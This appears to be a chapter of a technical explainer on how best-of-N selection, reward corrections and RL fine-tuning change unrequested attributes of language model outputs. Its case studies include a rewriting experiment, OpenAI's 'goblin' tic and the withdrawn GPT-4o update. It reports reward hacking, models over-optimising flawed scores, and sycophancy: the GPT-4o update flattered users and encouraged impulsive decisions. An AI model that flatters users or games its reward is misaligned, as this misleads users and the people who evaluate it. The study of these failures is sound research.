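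Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small model, Pythia-1.4B, and scored them with a reward model. They then defined a "true" quality that equalled the score for most responses but fell as the score rose among the highest-scoring ones. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, a more cautious selection rule achieved roughly 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N sampling from about 50 draws on.

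Such a small flaw matters because best-of-N sampling picks from the misleading 5% whenever at least one draw falls there. This happens 19% of the time with 4 draws, 56% with 16, and 92% with 50.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a general bound on how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of a better way of answering. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the score on the base model's ordinary outputs (the root of the mean squared error), on a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1. Let $C$ measure how rarely the base model produces good responses. If one response in ten is good and the goal is always to return a good one, $C$ is 10. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in quality is at most

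$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

once $N$ is large enough for the draws to include good responses. The first term falls as $N$ grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most $N$, so it can make the mean squared error of the score at most $N$ times as large, and its root at most $\sqrt{N}$ times as large.

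If we leave out the logarithm and the constant and set $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum falls from 0.67 for 16 draws to 0.19 for 160, then rises to 0.91 for 8,192. The actual shortfall need not rise with the bound, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which it does grow with $\sqrt{N}$.

Their experiments show that the effect of best-of-N sampling on accuracy depends on the reward model. They had Phi-3-Mini answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point. The last column shows results for their own method, which selects more cautiously.

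| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-8,192 was worse than taking a single answer with the smallest reward model, but it improved accuracy by 12% to 13% with the two largest, where the cautious method brought no benefit. The comparison also favors the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but kept $N$ at 8,192 for ordinary selection. A lower $N$ would have done better with the smallest reward model, since accuracy rose at first and then declined as $N$ increased. In many of their other tests, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods.

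### Selecting more cautiously

The simplest remedy is to use fewer draws. *Soft best-of-N* instead keeps all $N$ draws but picks one at random, choosing output $y_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y_i)}$. If four outputs score 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and $\lambda = 5$, the top output has a 59% chance of being picked and the second 36%, so a slightly inflated score no longer decides the result. When $\lambda$ is 0, all outputs are equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N sampling.

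Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average and returns the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average score. It therefore comes close to the ideal result of KL-regularised reinforcement learning without training.

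Developers must choose settings for these methods, and Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, to help. It needs both the ordinary score and a trustworthy one for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive to use every time. It searches for the point where stronger selection stops improving quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where quality and score are no longer correlated among the selected outputs.

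HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose the only good responses are those scoring between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%. The chance of getting a good response is 31% with a single draw, 35% with best-of-2, 12% with best-of-10 and 63% with best-of-100, so average quality has two turning points. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, HedgeTune could choose the wrong turning point.

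The cautious method from Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold:

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the threshold, which the algorithm sets so that the average weight is 1, and $\beta$ controls the degree of caution. Suppose a model produces four kinds of output equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.2, and the four kinds make up 0%, 17%, 33% and 50% of the selected outputs. Best-of-N sampling with many draws would return only the kind that scores 0.8. In the cautious method, extra draws make the algorithm follow these weights more closely but don't make selection stronger. A developer can therefore use as many draws as the budget allows and only has to tune $\beta$.

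Evidence on these remedies is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the approach of Khalaf and colleagues improves little on ordinary best-of-N sampling. It suggests this is because ordinary selection already stays close to the base model unless $N$ grows exponentially, which is consistent with how slowly the KL formula grows with $N$. It also cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates in models that control robots. Moderate settings often beat ordinary selection, but no single setting was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

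None of these methods adds an untargeted attribute to the score. They can prevent the damage from selecting too strongly, but they don't make selection more precise, because they reduce side effects only by also reducing the intended change.

### Correcting the score

A more direct remedy is to change what the score rewards. Reward models often favour long answers, so selecting with one can make answers longer as a side effect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to correct for length. Best-of-N sampling selected shorter answers with this model than with the uncorrected one. An earlier method, ODIN, also avoided very long answers, but mostly shifted selection to medium-length ones.

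Correcting a reward model's bias towards one attribute can shift the bias to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when the model relies on several features that are correlated with quality and with each other. If length no longer raises the score, selection may favour confident wording or agreement with the user instead. Longer answers are also sometimes better. The paper cites a study by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

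A developer can look for such shifts by comparing the answers selected with the old and new scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this with fixed pools of 16, 64 and 256 answers per prompt. The original and corrected reward models score the same answers, so any difference in selection must come from the scores. The paper compares the selected answers on quality, wordiness and number of words. Measuring formality and agreement with the user would show whether correcting for length had also changed those attributes.

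## Reinforcement learning with side effects in the reward

Best-of-128 sampling had shown that Llama-3.1-8B seldom produces its best rewrites. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to make these rewrites more common, with a reward that falls when a rewrite misses the target attribute or changes the untargeted one.

They used the narrower two-attribute setting, in which each request names either reading difficulty or formality and the other should not change.

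The training set has 384 source texts. The main text reports 16 requests per source text and 3,072 in total, but 384 × 16 is 6,144. The appendix reports 8 requests per source text, which matches the total of 3,072. The 1,024 test requests use 64 other texts.

### How a training step works

For each request, the model writes 64 rewrites with the sampling settings from the best-of-N experiments. A program computes each rewrite's coordinates, and the reward is the negative of the steering error. A rewrite that misses the requested point by 0.1 gets a reward of −0.1, and one that misses by 0.5 gets −0.5. (The formal objective squares the distance, which makes large misses count for more.)

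A reward of −0.3 may be good for a hard request and poor for an easy one. The algorithm therefore compares each rewrite with the other 63 for the same request. The difference is the leave-one-out advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{63}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If one rewrite misses by 0.1 and the others miss by 0.3 on average, its advantage is 0.2. Training makes rewrites with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

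The algorithm then keeps the eight rewrites with the highest rewards and the eight with the lowest, and discards the other 48. Rewrites near the average have advantages close to zero, so the model would learn little from them. If the rewards for a request are normally distributed, the rewards of the 16 it keeps are on average about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean.

Chang and colleagues call their algorithm a variant of LOOP (leave-one-out proximal policy optimization). The "proximal" part normally limits how far the model can move when it learns several times from the same batch of outputs. They train on each batch only once and drop this limit. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that LOOP with a single update per batch is the same as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an older and simpler method.

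Chang and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, that compares pairs of rewrites. For a better rewrite $y$ and a worse one $y'$, it measures

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)/\pi_0(y' \mid x)} - \frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\tau}$$

The first part is how much training has shifted probability from $y'$ to $y$, and the second is how much better $y$ scored. The regulariser is meant to bring $\Delta$ close to zero, so that the shift in probability grows with the difference in reward. The researchers set $\tau = 1$, so if the two rewrites miss by 0.1 and 0.5, their rewards differ by 0.4, and training should multiply the odds of the better rewrite relative to the worse one by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

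Training also includes a weak KL penalty for moving away from the base model, with $\beta = 0.01$. In the ideal solution from the opening section, a reward difference of 0.4 would multiply the odds by $e^{0.4/0.01} = e^{40}$. The regulariser pushes towards the much smaller shift that the ideal solution would give at $\beta = 1$. Because the two terms favour very different amounts of change, the result depends on how training balances them.

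The paper's formula also adds $\Delta^2$ to a quantity that training maximises, which would push $\Delta$ away from zero. This is presumably a sign error in the text. Anyone repeating the training would have to check the code, where MLD3 lists RL fine-tuning as supported but undocumented.

The training uses low-rank adaptation, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. The correction to each adapted weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. With the study's rank of 256, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 2.1 million adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which saves memory.

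Each update uses four requests, so one pass through the training set takes 768 updates and 196,608 rewrites. Best-of-128 sampling generates 131,072 rewrites to answer the 1,024 test requests, while the trained model generates one per request.

### The target improved, the side effects did not

The table gives averages over the test requests.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
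| Base model, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Base model, best-of-128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After RL, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

These figures come from the published version. An earlier version gives the base model's steering error as 0.210, apparently copied from the row below. The text of both versions gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, which is the best-of-128 figure, but only the table's 0.160 fits the text's description of the trained model as lagging behind the base model.

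RL reduced the steering error by 60%, twice the reduction from best-of-128 sampling. The trained model's error is little more than half that of best-of-128, so Chang and colleagues understate the result when they write that it "rivals" best-of-128. Best-of-N sampling can only choose among the base model's rewrites, and most of those changed the target too little. Even the best of 128 had an average miscalibration of 0.683. RL isn't limited to the base model's rewrites, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch.

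Nearly all of the improvement comes from hitting the target more accurately, as miscalibration fell by 70%. Orthogonality, the share of the movement that went in an unrequested direction, rose slightly even though the reward penalised side effects in every training step.

### How copying flatters the base model

The base model's 135 copied texts, 13.2% of the test, each count as having an orthogonality of zero. Without them, the base model's average rises from 0.147 to $0.147 \times 1024/889 \approx 0.169$, slightly above the trained model's 0.160. The apparent increase in side effects after training may therefore be due to copying alone.

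The base model's orthogonality scores have an average of 0.147 and a standard deviation of 0.328. For scores between 0 and 1, this is possible only if at least two-thirds of them are below 0.1. Many of these low-scoring rewrites, including some that weren't exact copies, probably altered the text too little for the binned scores to change, which would also explain why the average miscalibration was almost 1.

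After training, the model no longer copied any source texts, which is unsurprising given the reward. If a user asks for a change of 0.5, a copy gets a reward of −0.5, and almost any attempt in the right direction gets a higher one. A copy is therefore likely to be among the eight worst rewrites, so training discourages copying.

The trained model also edited more of each text. Chang and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1. The average BLEU between rewrite and source was 0.864 for the base model, 0.761 for best-of-128 and 0.529 after RL.

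Because orthogonality is a proportion, these larger edits can have larger side effects at the same orthogonality score. With an orthogonality of 0.16, moving a text by 0.4 instead of 0.1 raises the unrequested change from 0.016 to 0.064, about two-thirds of a school grade. Users of the trained model could therefore see more unrequested change than users of the base model, which often returned the original text.

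The unrequested change is never larger than the steering error, so after training it averages at most 0.119, equivalent to 1.2 school grades or 3.4 formality points. The true average must be lower, because part of the steering error still comes from missing the target.

The researchers' flow diagrams for the trained model show that requests about difficulty affected formality less than before, but requests about formality still affected difficulty noticeably.

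### Rewarding only one kind of error

Chang and colleagues also trained the model with two partial rewards, one for low miscalibration and the other for low orthogonality.

| Reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Each partial reward gives the same score to some very different rewrites. Suppose a text has difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.4, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 and keep formality at 0.4. The table shows how five possible outputs would score.

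| Output | Miscalibration | Orthogonality | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.4), as requested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.65, 0.45), nearly right | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| (0.7, 0.8), hard but far too formal | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| (0.4, 0.4), a copy | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| (0.1, 0.4), easier instead of harder | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |

A reward for low miscalibration gives the far too formal text the maximum score. It doesn't penalize changes in formality, so formality changes with whatever edits raise difficulty. In the experiment, average orthogonality rose to 0.366, more than twice the base model's.

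A reward for low orthogonality is highest when the model copies the text unchanged, but also when it moves the text in the wrong direction without changing the other attribute. Copying would have produced a miscalibration of exactly 1. The trained model averaged 1.463, so it often moved the text in the wrong direction or by more than twice the requested amount. It left the other attribute almost unchanged, but its steering error was worse than the base model's.

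The miscalibration-only reward led to worse miscalibration (0.542) than the full reward (0.294). This is harder to explain, because hitting the target should be easier when formality doesn't affect the reward. Chang and colleagues suspect that a reward with large flat regions, where many different outputs score the same, makes the model overfit to its training texts.

Another possible reason is how miscalibration is calculated. An error of 0.1 counts as 1 if the user asked for a change of 0.1, but only 0.14 if the user asked for 0.7. If the reward used this score, small requests would have dominated training.

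Chance may also have affected the results. The experiments used about 24 GPU-days of training, enough for four main runs of six GPU-days each. Testing three rewards takes at least three runs, which left little room for repeats to show how much results vary between runs. The large differences in orthogonality fit what the rewards encourage, but the comparison between 0.542 and 0.294 needs more runs.

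The full reward also makes a trade-off. It treats an error of 0.1 in formality as being as bad as an error of 0.1 in difficulty, so it will accept a small side effect in return for a larger gain on the target. The orthogonality-only run shows that the model can keep the other attribute much stiller when nothing else counts. A developer who cares more about side effects could give them extra weight, for example with

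$$r = -\sqrt{(\text{error on the target})^2 + \lambda\,(\text{change in the other attribute})^2}$$

and a $\lambda$ greater than 1. Chang and colleagues did not test such weights, so it is unknown how much accuracy on the target a developer would have to give up.

### Did training separate difficulty from formality?

Chang and colleagues claim that RL disentangled the two attributes. As an earlier section showed, models do worse on anti-correlated requests, such as "more formal and easier to read", than on correlated ones, such as "more formal and harder to read". They tested the trained model on both kinds, although each training request had named only one attribute. The table gives average orthogonality.

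| | Correlated requests | Anti-correlated requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 0.216 | 0.330 | 0.114 |
| Base model, best-of-128 | 0.238 | 0.341 | 0.103 |
| After RL, one attempt | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.005 |

The gap between anti-correlated and correlated requests almost disappeared, but about nine-tenths of the change came from the model doing worse on correlated requests, which used to be easy. Orthogonality on those requests rose by 0.106. The researchers conclude that the trained model handles anti-correlated requests better, though orthogonality on them fell by only 0.013.

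These scores also measure uneven fulfilment rather than side effects, because the requests name both attributes.

Worse scores on correlated requests could still be a sign of disentanglement. If a base model always makes texts more formal when it makes them harder, it will do well when a user wants both. A model without this link has to make each change separately and may get the balance wrong. It would be equally likely to do so on correlated and anti-correlated requests, which matches the pattern after training. If this is right, training removed the model's tendency to change both attributes together but did not make it much better at balancing two changes.

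Copying makes the comparison less certain. If the base model copied 13.2% of the texts in this test too, its orthogonality without those copies would be 0.249 on correlated requests and 0.380 on anti-correlated ones. The result would then be more balanced, with RL improving the anti-correlated score by 0.063 and worsening the correlated one by 0.073. The paper gives the copying rate only for requests that name one attribute, so this calculation is an illustration.

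Copying probably doesn't explain everything. To account for the whole rise on correlated requests, the base model would have had to copy a third of those texts. Best-of-128 sampling returns a copy only if none of the other 127 rewrites is closer to the request, yet its gap was 0.103, almost as large as the base model's. The preference for one direction therefore exists in the base model's actual rewrites, and selecting among them did not remove it.

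Steering error would be a better test of whether users get what they ask for, and Chang and colleagues report that the gap narrowed on that measure too. A change on either side of the gap could again explain this, but steering error fell so much on single-attribute requests that a real improvement on anti-correlated ones is plausible.

### Shorter sentences in a Reddit post

The paper's example of disentanglement is the Reddit post about a night out, which the user wanted "more formal, and easier to read". The base model had used long words that made the post much harder to read. The trained model's rewrite almost exactly matched the solution calculated earlier, with sentences of about 13 words and a smaller increase in word length.

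| | Source | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 22.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| Syllables per word | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Reading grade | 6.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Formality score | 41.2 | 64.0 | 53.7 |

The longer words in the trained model's rewrite add $11.8 \times 0.3 \approx 3.5$ grades and the shorter sentences remove $0.39 \times 10 = 3.9$, so the two changes nearly cancel out. The opening, "well this happened last night past midnight", became "The events of last night occurred after midnight." In places, the model made the text more formal by adding detail, such as that the woman had moved to Toronto "after completing her high school education".

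The rewrite still falls well short of the request. The model made the text more formal without making it harder to read, but the text became only 0.2 school grades easier. "Easier to read" without "slightly" stands for a change of at least 0.2, which equals two grades. If the user had asked for equal changes in both attributes, orthogonality would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.67.

The improvement in steering error is larger than the paper indicates. The paper reports an error of 0.623 for the base model's rewrite and 0.366 for the trained model's. But the base model's rewrite is at the top of the difficulty scale and the requested point is at 0.12 or below, so the base model's error must have been at least 0.88.

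Chang and colleagues chose this example because it had the largest improvement in the error at right angles to the request, so it shows the trained model at its best. They warn against generalising from it.

### Filler words in a news article

The second example is the news article about the singer Natalia Kills, which the base model had copied word for word when asked to make it "much more informal". The trained model's version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Adverbs rose from 4.3% of the words to 14.2%, and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. The formality score fell by 17.3 points, from 56.7 to 39.4. About half of that drop came directly from the increase in adverbs and interjections. The new score is below the bottom of the scale, so the model fully met the request.

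It also made the text harder to read, according to the formula. The filler words lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which added $0.39 \times 10 = 3.9$ grades, while shorter words lowered the grade by about 1.2. The reading grade therefore rose from 9.9 to 12.6, although the user had not asked for any change in difficulty. Splitting the text into sentences of about 26 words would have kept the grade where it was. The same model had shortened its sentences in the Reddit post, where the request mentioned reading difficulty.

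This pair of outputs shows that the less useful output can have the better orthogonality score. The copied article has an orthogonality of 0 and a steering error of 0.564, while the informal version has an orthogonality of about 0.43 and a steering error of 0.267. A user who wanted an informal article would presumably prefer the informal version, or could at least use it.

The example is again unusual, because the researchers picked the article that the trained model changed most among those the base model had copied. But it shows that the weakness of the formulas described earlier can affect training. The model earned a high reward by using filler words, where a human editor would more likely have used contractions and plainer verbs. The formulas may therefore exaggerate both the success and the side effect.

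The test cannot reveal this because it uses the same formulas as the training reward, even though its texts were new to the model. Human ratings of the trained model's rewrites would show whether readers also find them more informal, and whether they find the reading level unchanged.

A reward can also penalise changes to the content. *RLDE* (2026) trains a system to edit documents by rewarding better readability, fluency and grammar. It subtracts a penalty if the new version's meaning is too far from the old one's, and another if the text becomes too short, since a system could otherwise raise its readability score by deleting text. Both penalties apply only beyond a threshold. The reward used by Chang and colleagues has no term for meaning, and the weak KL penalty and the regulariser protect meaning only indirectly.

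## Fine-tuning when the objective ignores other attributes

Chang and colleagues trained their model with a reward that penalised changes in the attribute the user wanted to keep. Most rewards have no such penalty. A developer who wants playful answers will usually score only playfulness, and training can then change any attribute that tends to accompany high scores, as the covariance rule predicts.

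That rule applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't explain why a habit learned under one prompt also appears under others. This happens because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose a small training step of size $\epsilon$ makes an output $y$ more likely for prompt $x$, in proportion to its advantage $A$. The log-probability of another output $y'$ for another prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

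$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \epsilon\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

Each gradient shows which weights matter for its output. If a model had separate weights for each prompt, the product of the two gradients would be zero and nothing would transfer. In a real model, many of the weights that produce a joke in a story also produce one in a physics lesson, so the product is often positive. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way, with $A = 1$ for every example.

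### A reward for nerdiness that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of this kind through several versions of ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, whose standing instructions were to act as an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also rewarded this personality in RL, without intending to encourage metaphors about goblins.

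The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

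The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions alone might have explained this difference. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the outputs with these words. This is close to a direct measurement of the covariance between an attribute and a reward, although the percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

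OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without it. This would happen if training added a constant to the model's score for the word "goblin" in every context. As long as the word is rare, that multiplies its probability by about the same factor everywhere. A hypothetical rise from 1 in 100 responses to 2 in 100 under the Nerdy prompt would then come with a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 elsewhere, which few people would notice.

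The tic grew stronger when OpenAI used some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, because the next model could learn to imitate a tic that the reward had favoured. If selection doubles the share of examples with a creature word in each round, and each new model copies that share exactly, three rounds multiply it by eight. In GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

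OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

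OpenAI resorted to a negative prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding app. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI told the model never to mention goblins and similar creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

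All of this is OpenAI's own analysis, based on training runs and user traffic that outsiders can't inspect. The audit of the reward is the strongest part, because it compares outputs for the same task. The evidence for transfer is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the Nerdy reward, and some other part of training could have made creature words more common in both conditions.

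### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. A change in rewards had made the updated model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first blamed the GPT‑4o update's sycophancy on too much reliance on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

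This can happen when training uses a weighted sum of two rewards. Suppose agreement with the user has a covariance of −0.2 with the main reward and +0.3 with the thumbs ratings. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the combined covariance is $0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.15$, and training makes the model less agreeable. With equal weights it is +0.05, and training makes the model more agreeable. The covariance with the main reward is still negative in the second case, but the main reward has too little weight to offset the thumbs ratings. These numbers are made up because OpenAI didn't publish its own. The company also called its diagnosis an early assessment.

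Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The metrics in such trials include thumbs ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it well in both. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

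OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing the system prompt on the Sunday night, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour or personality problems could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

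The first post also promised users a choice of several default personalities. The Nerdy reward later came from training for that kind of feature.

### Why preference training makes answers longer

Length is the best-documented attribute that changes in this way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RL on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). Language models acting as simulated annotators then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

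| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RL | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RL | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after RL on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
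| Win rate after RL on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find how much of the reward gain was not due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training. The share of the gain not due to length was largest on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit and couldn't grow much.

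The run in the last row used a reward that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. This reward did about as well as the learned one, which for WebGPT had required thousands of human judgements. The annotators' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but won only 48%.

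So rewarding length alone also changed something else that the annotators liked, a welcome side effect. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding would move the model far from its original distribution, so the penalty may have led the model to reach the target length with more description instead. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

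The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs and found that the reward models learned little from most of them. The models were confident mainly on pairs where length indicated which answer people preferred, and many of their confident mistakes came from choosing the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one.

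Balancing the data gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.09, and answers after RL averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. The annotators preferred these answers to the standard RL answers in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

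### Correcting rewards for length and style

Reward models have improved since 2023, but some now penalise length instead of rewarding it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score each correct version above the incorrect answer equally often. The oldest model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the length bias, penalised it, sometimes so much that they scored the shorter, incorrect answer higher.

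The same reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues correct such biases inside the reward model. For length, they find the direction $\mathbf{p}$ that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, in the same way as for activation steering, and scale it to length one. Instead of adding this direction, they remove it from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computes a reward:

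$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This reduced the biases about length, expressions of doubt and the order of answers, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It was much less effective against sycophancy and a newly found tendency to favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models, apparently because a single direction can't represent those two biases.

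Other corrections have had smaller effects. The most effective correction tested in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.533, for a standard reward model, to 0.468. Length then accounted for 22% of the variation in reward instead of 28%.

A correlation near zero can also be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examined a published correction that had reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling and the RL methods described here compare answers to the same prompt. In same-prompt comparisons, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics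 problems, the same correction left all five reward models favouring longer answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested its argument that correcting one bias can strengthen another. In an RL experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a length penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. RL without a penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

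The paper interprets the result as a shift in optimisation from length to confidence. A more direct explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, so penalising length partly penalises doubt. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Either way, a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy, which did not change, would have considered the correction a success. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed in the paper included enough measurements to rule out such a shift.

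A correction doesn't have to reduce quality, however. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with a standard RL method increased its average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. During that run, answers first became longer, then shrank once quality had stabilised. The score and token count don't show whether the model also became more confident, so it would be useful to add the test from *Reward Bias Substitution*.

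### Finding the responsible training data

Few side effects are as easy to search for in the data as OpenAI's "goblin". *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour. It measures how preference training changed the model's activations on test questions that bring out the behaviour, then ranks the training pairs by how closely they match that change.

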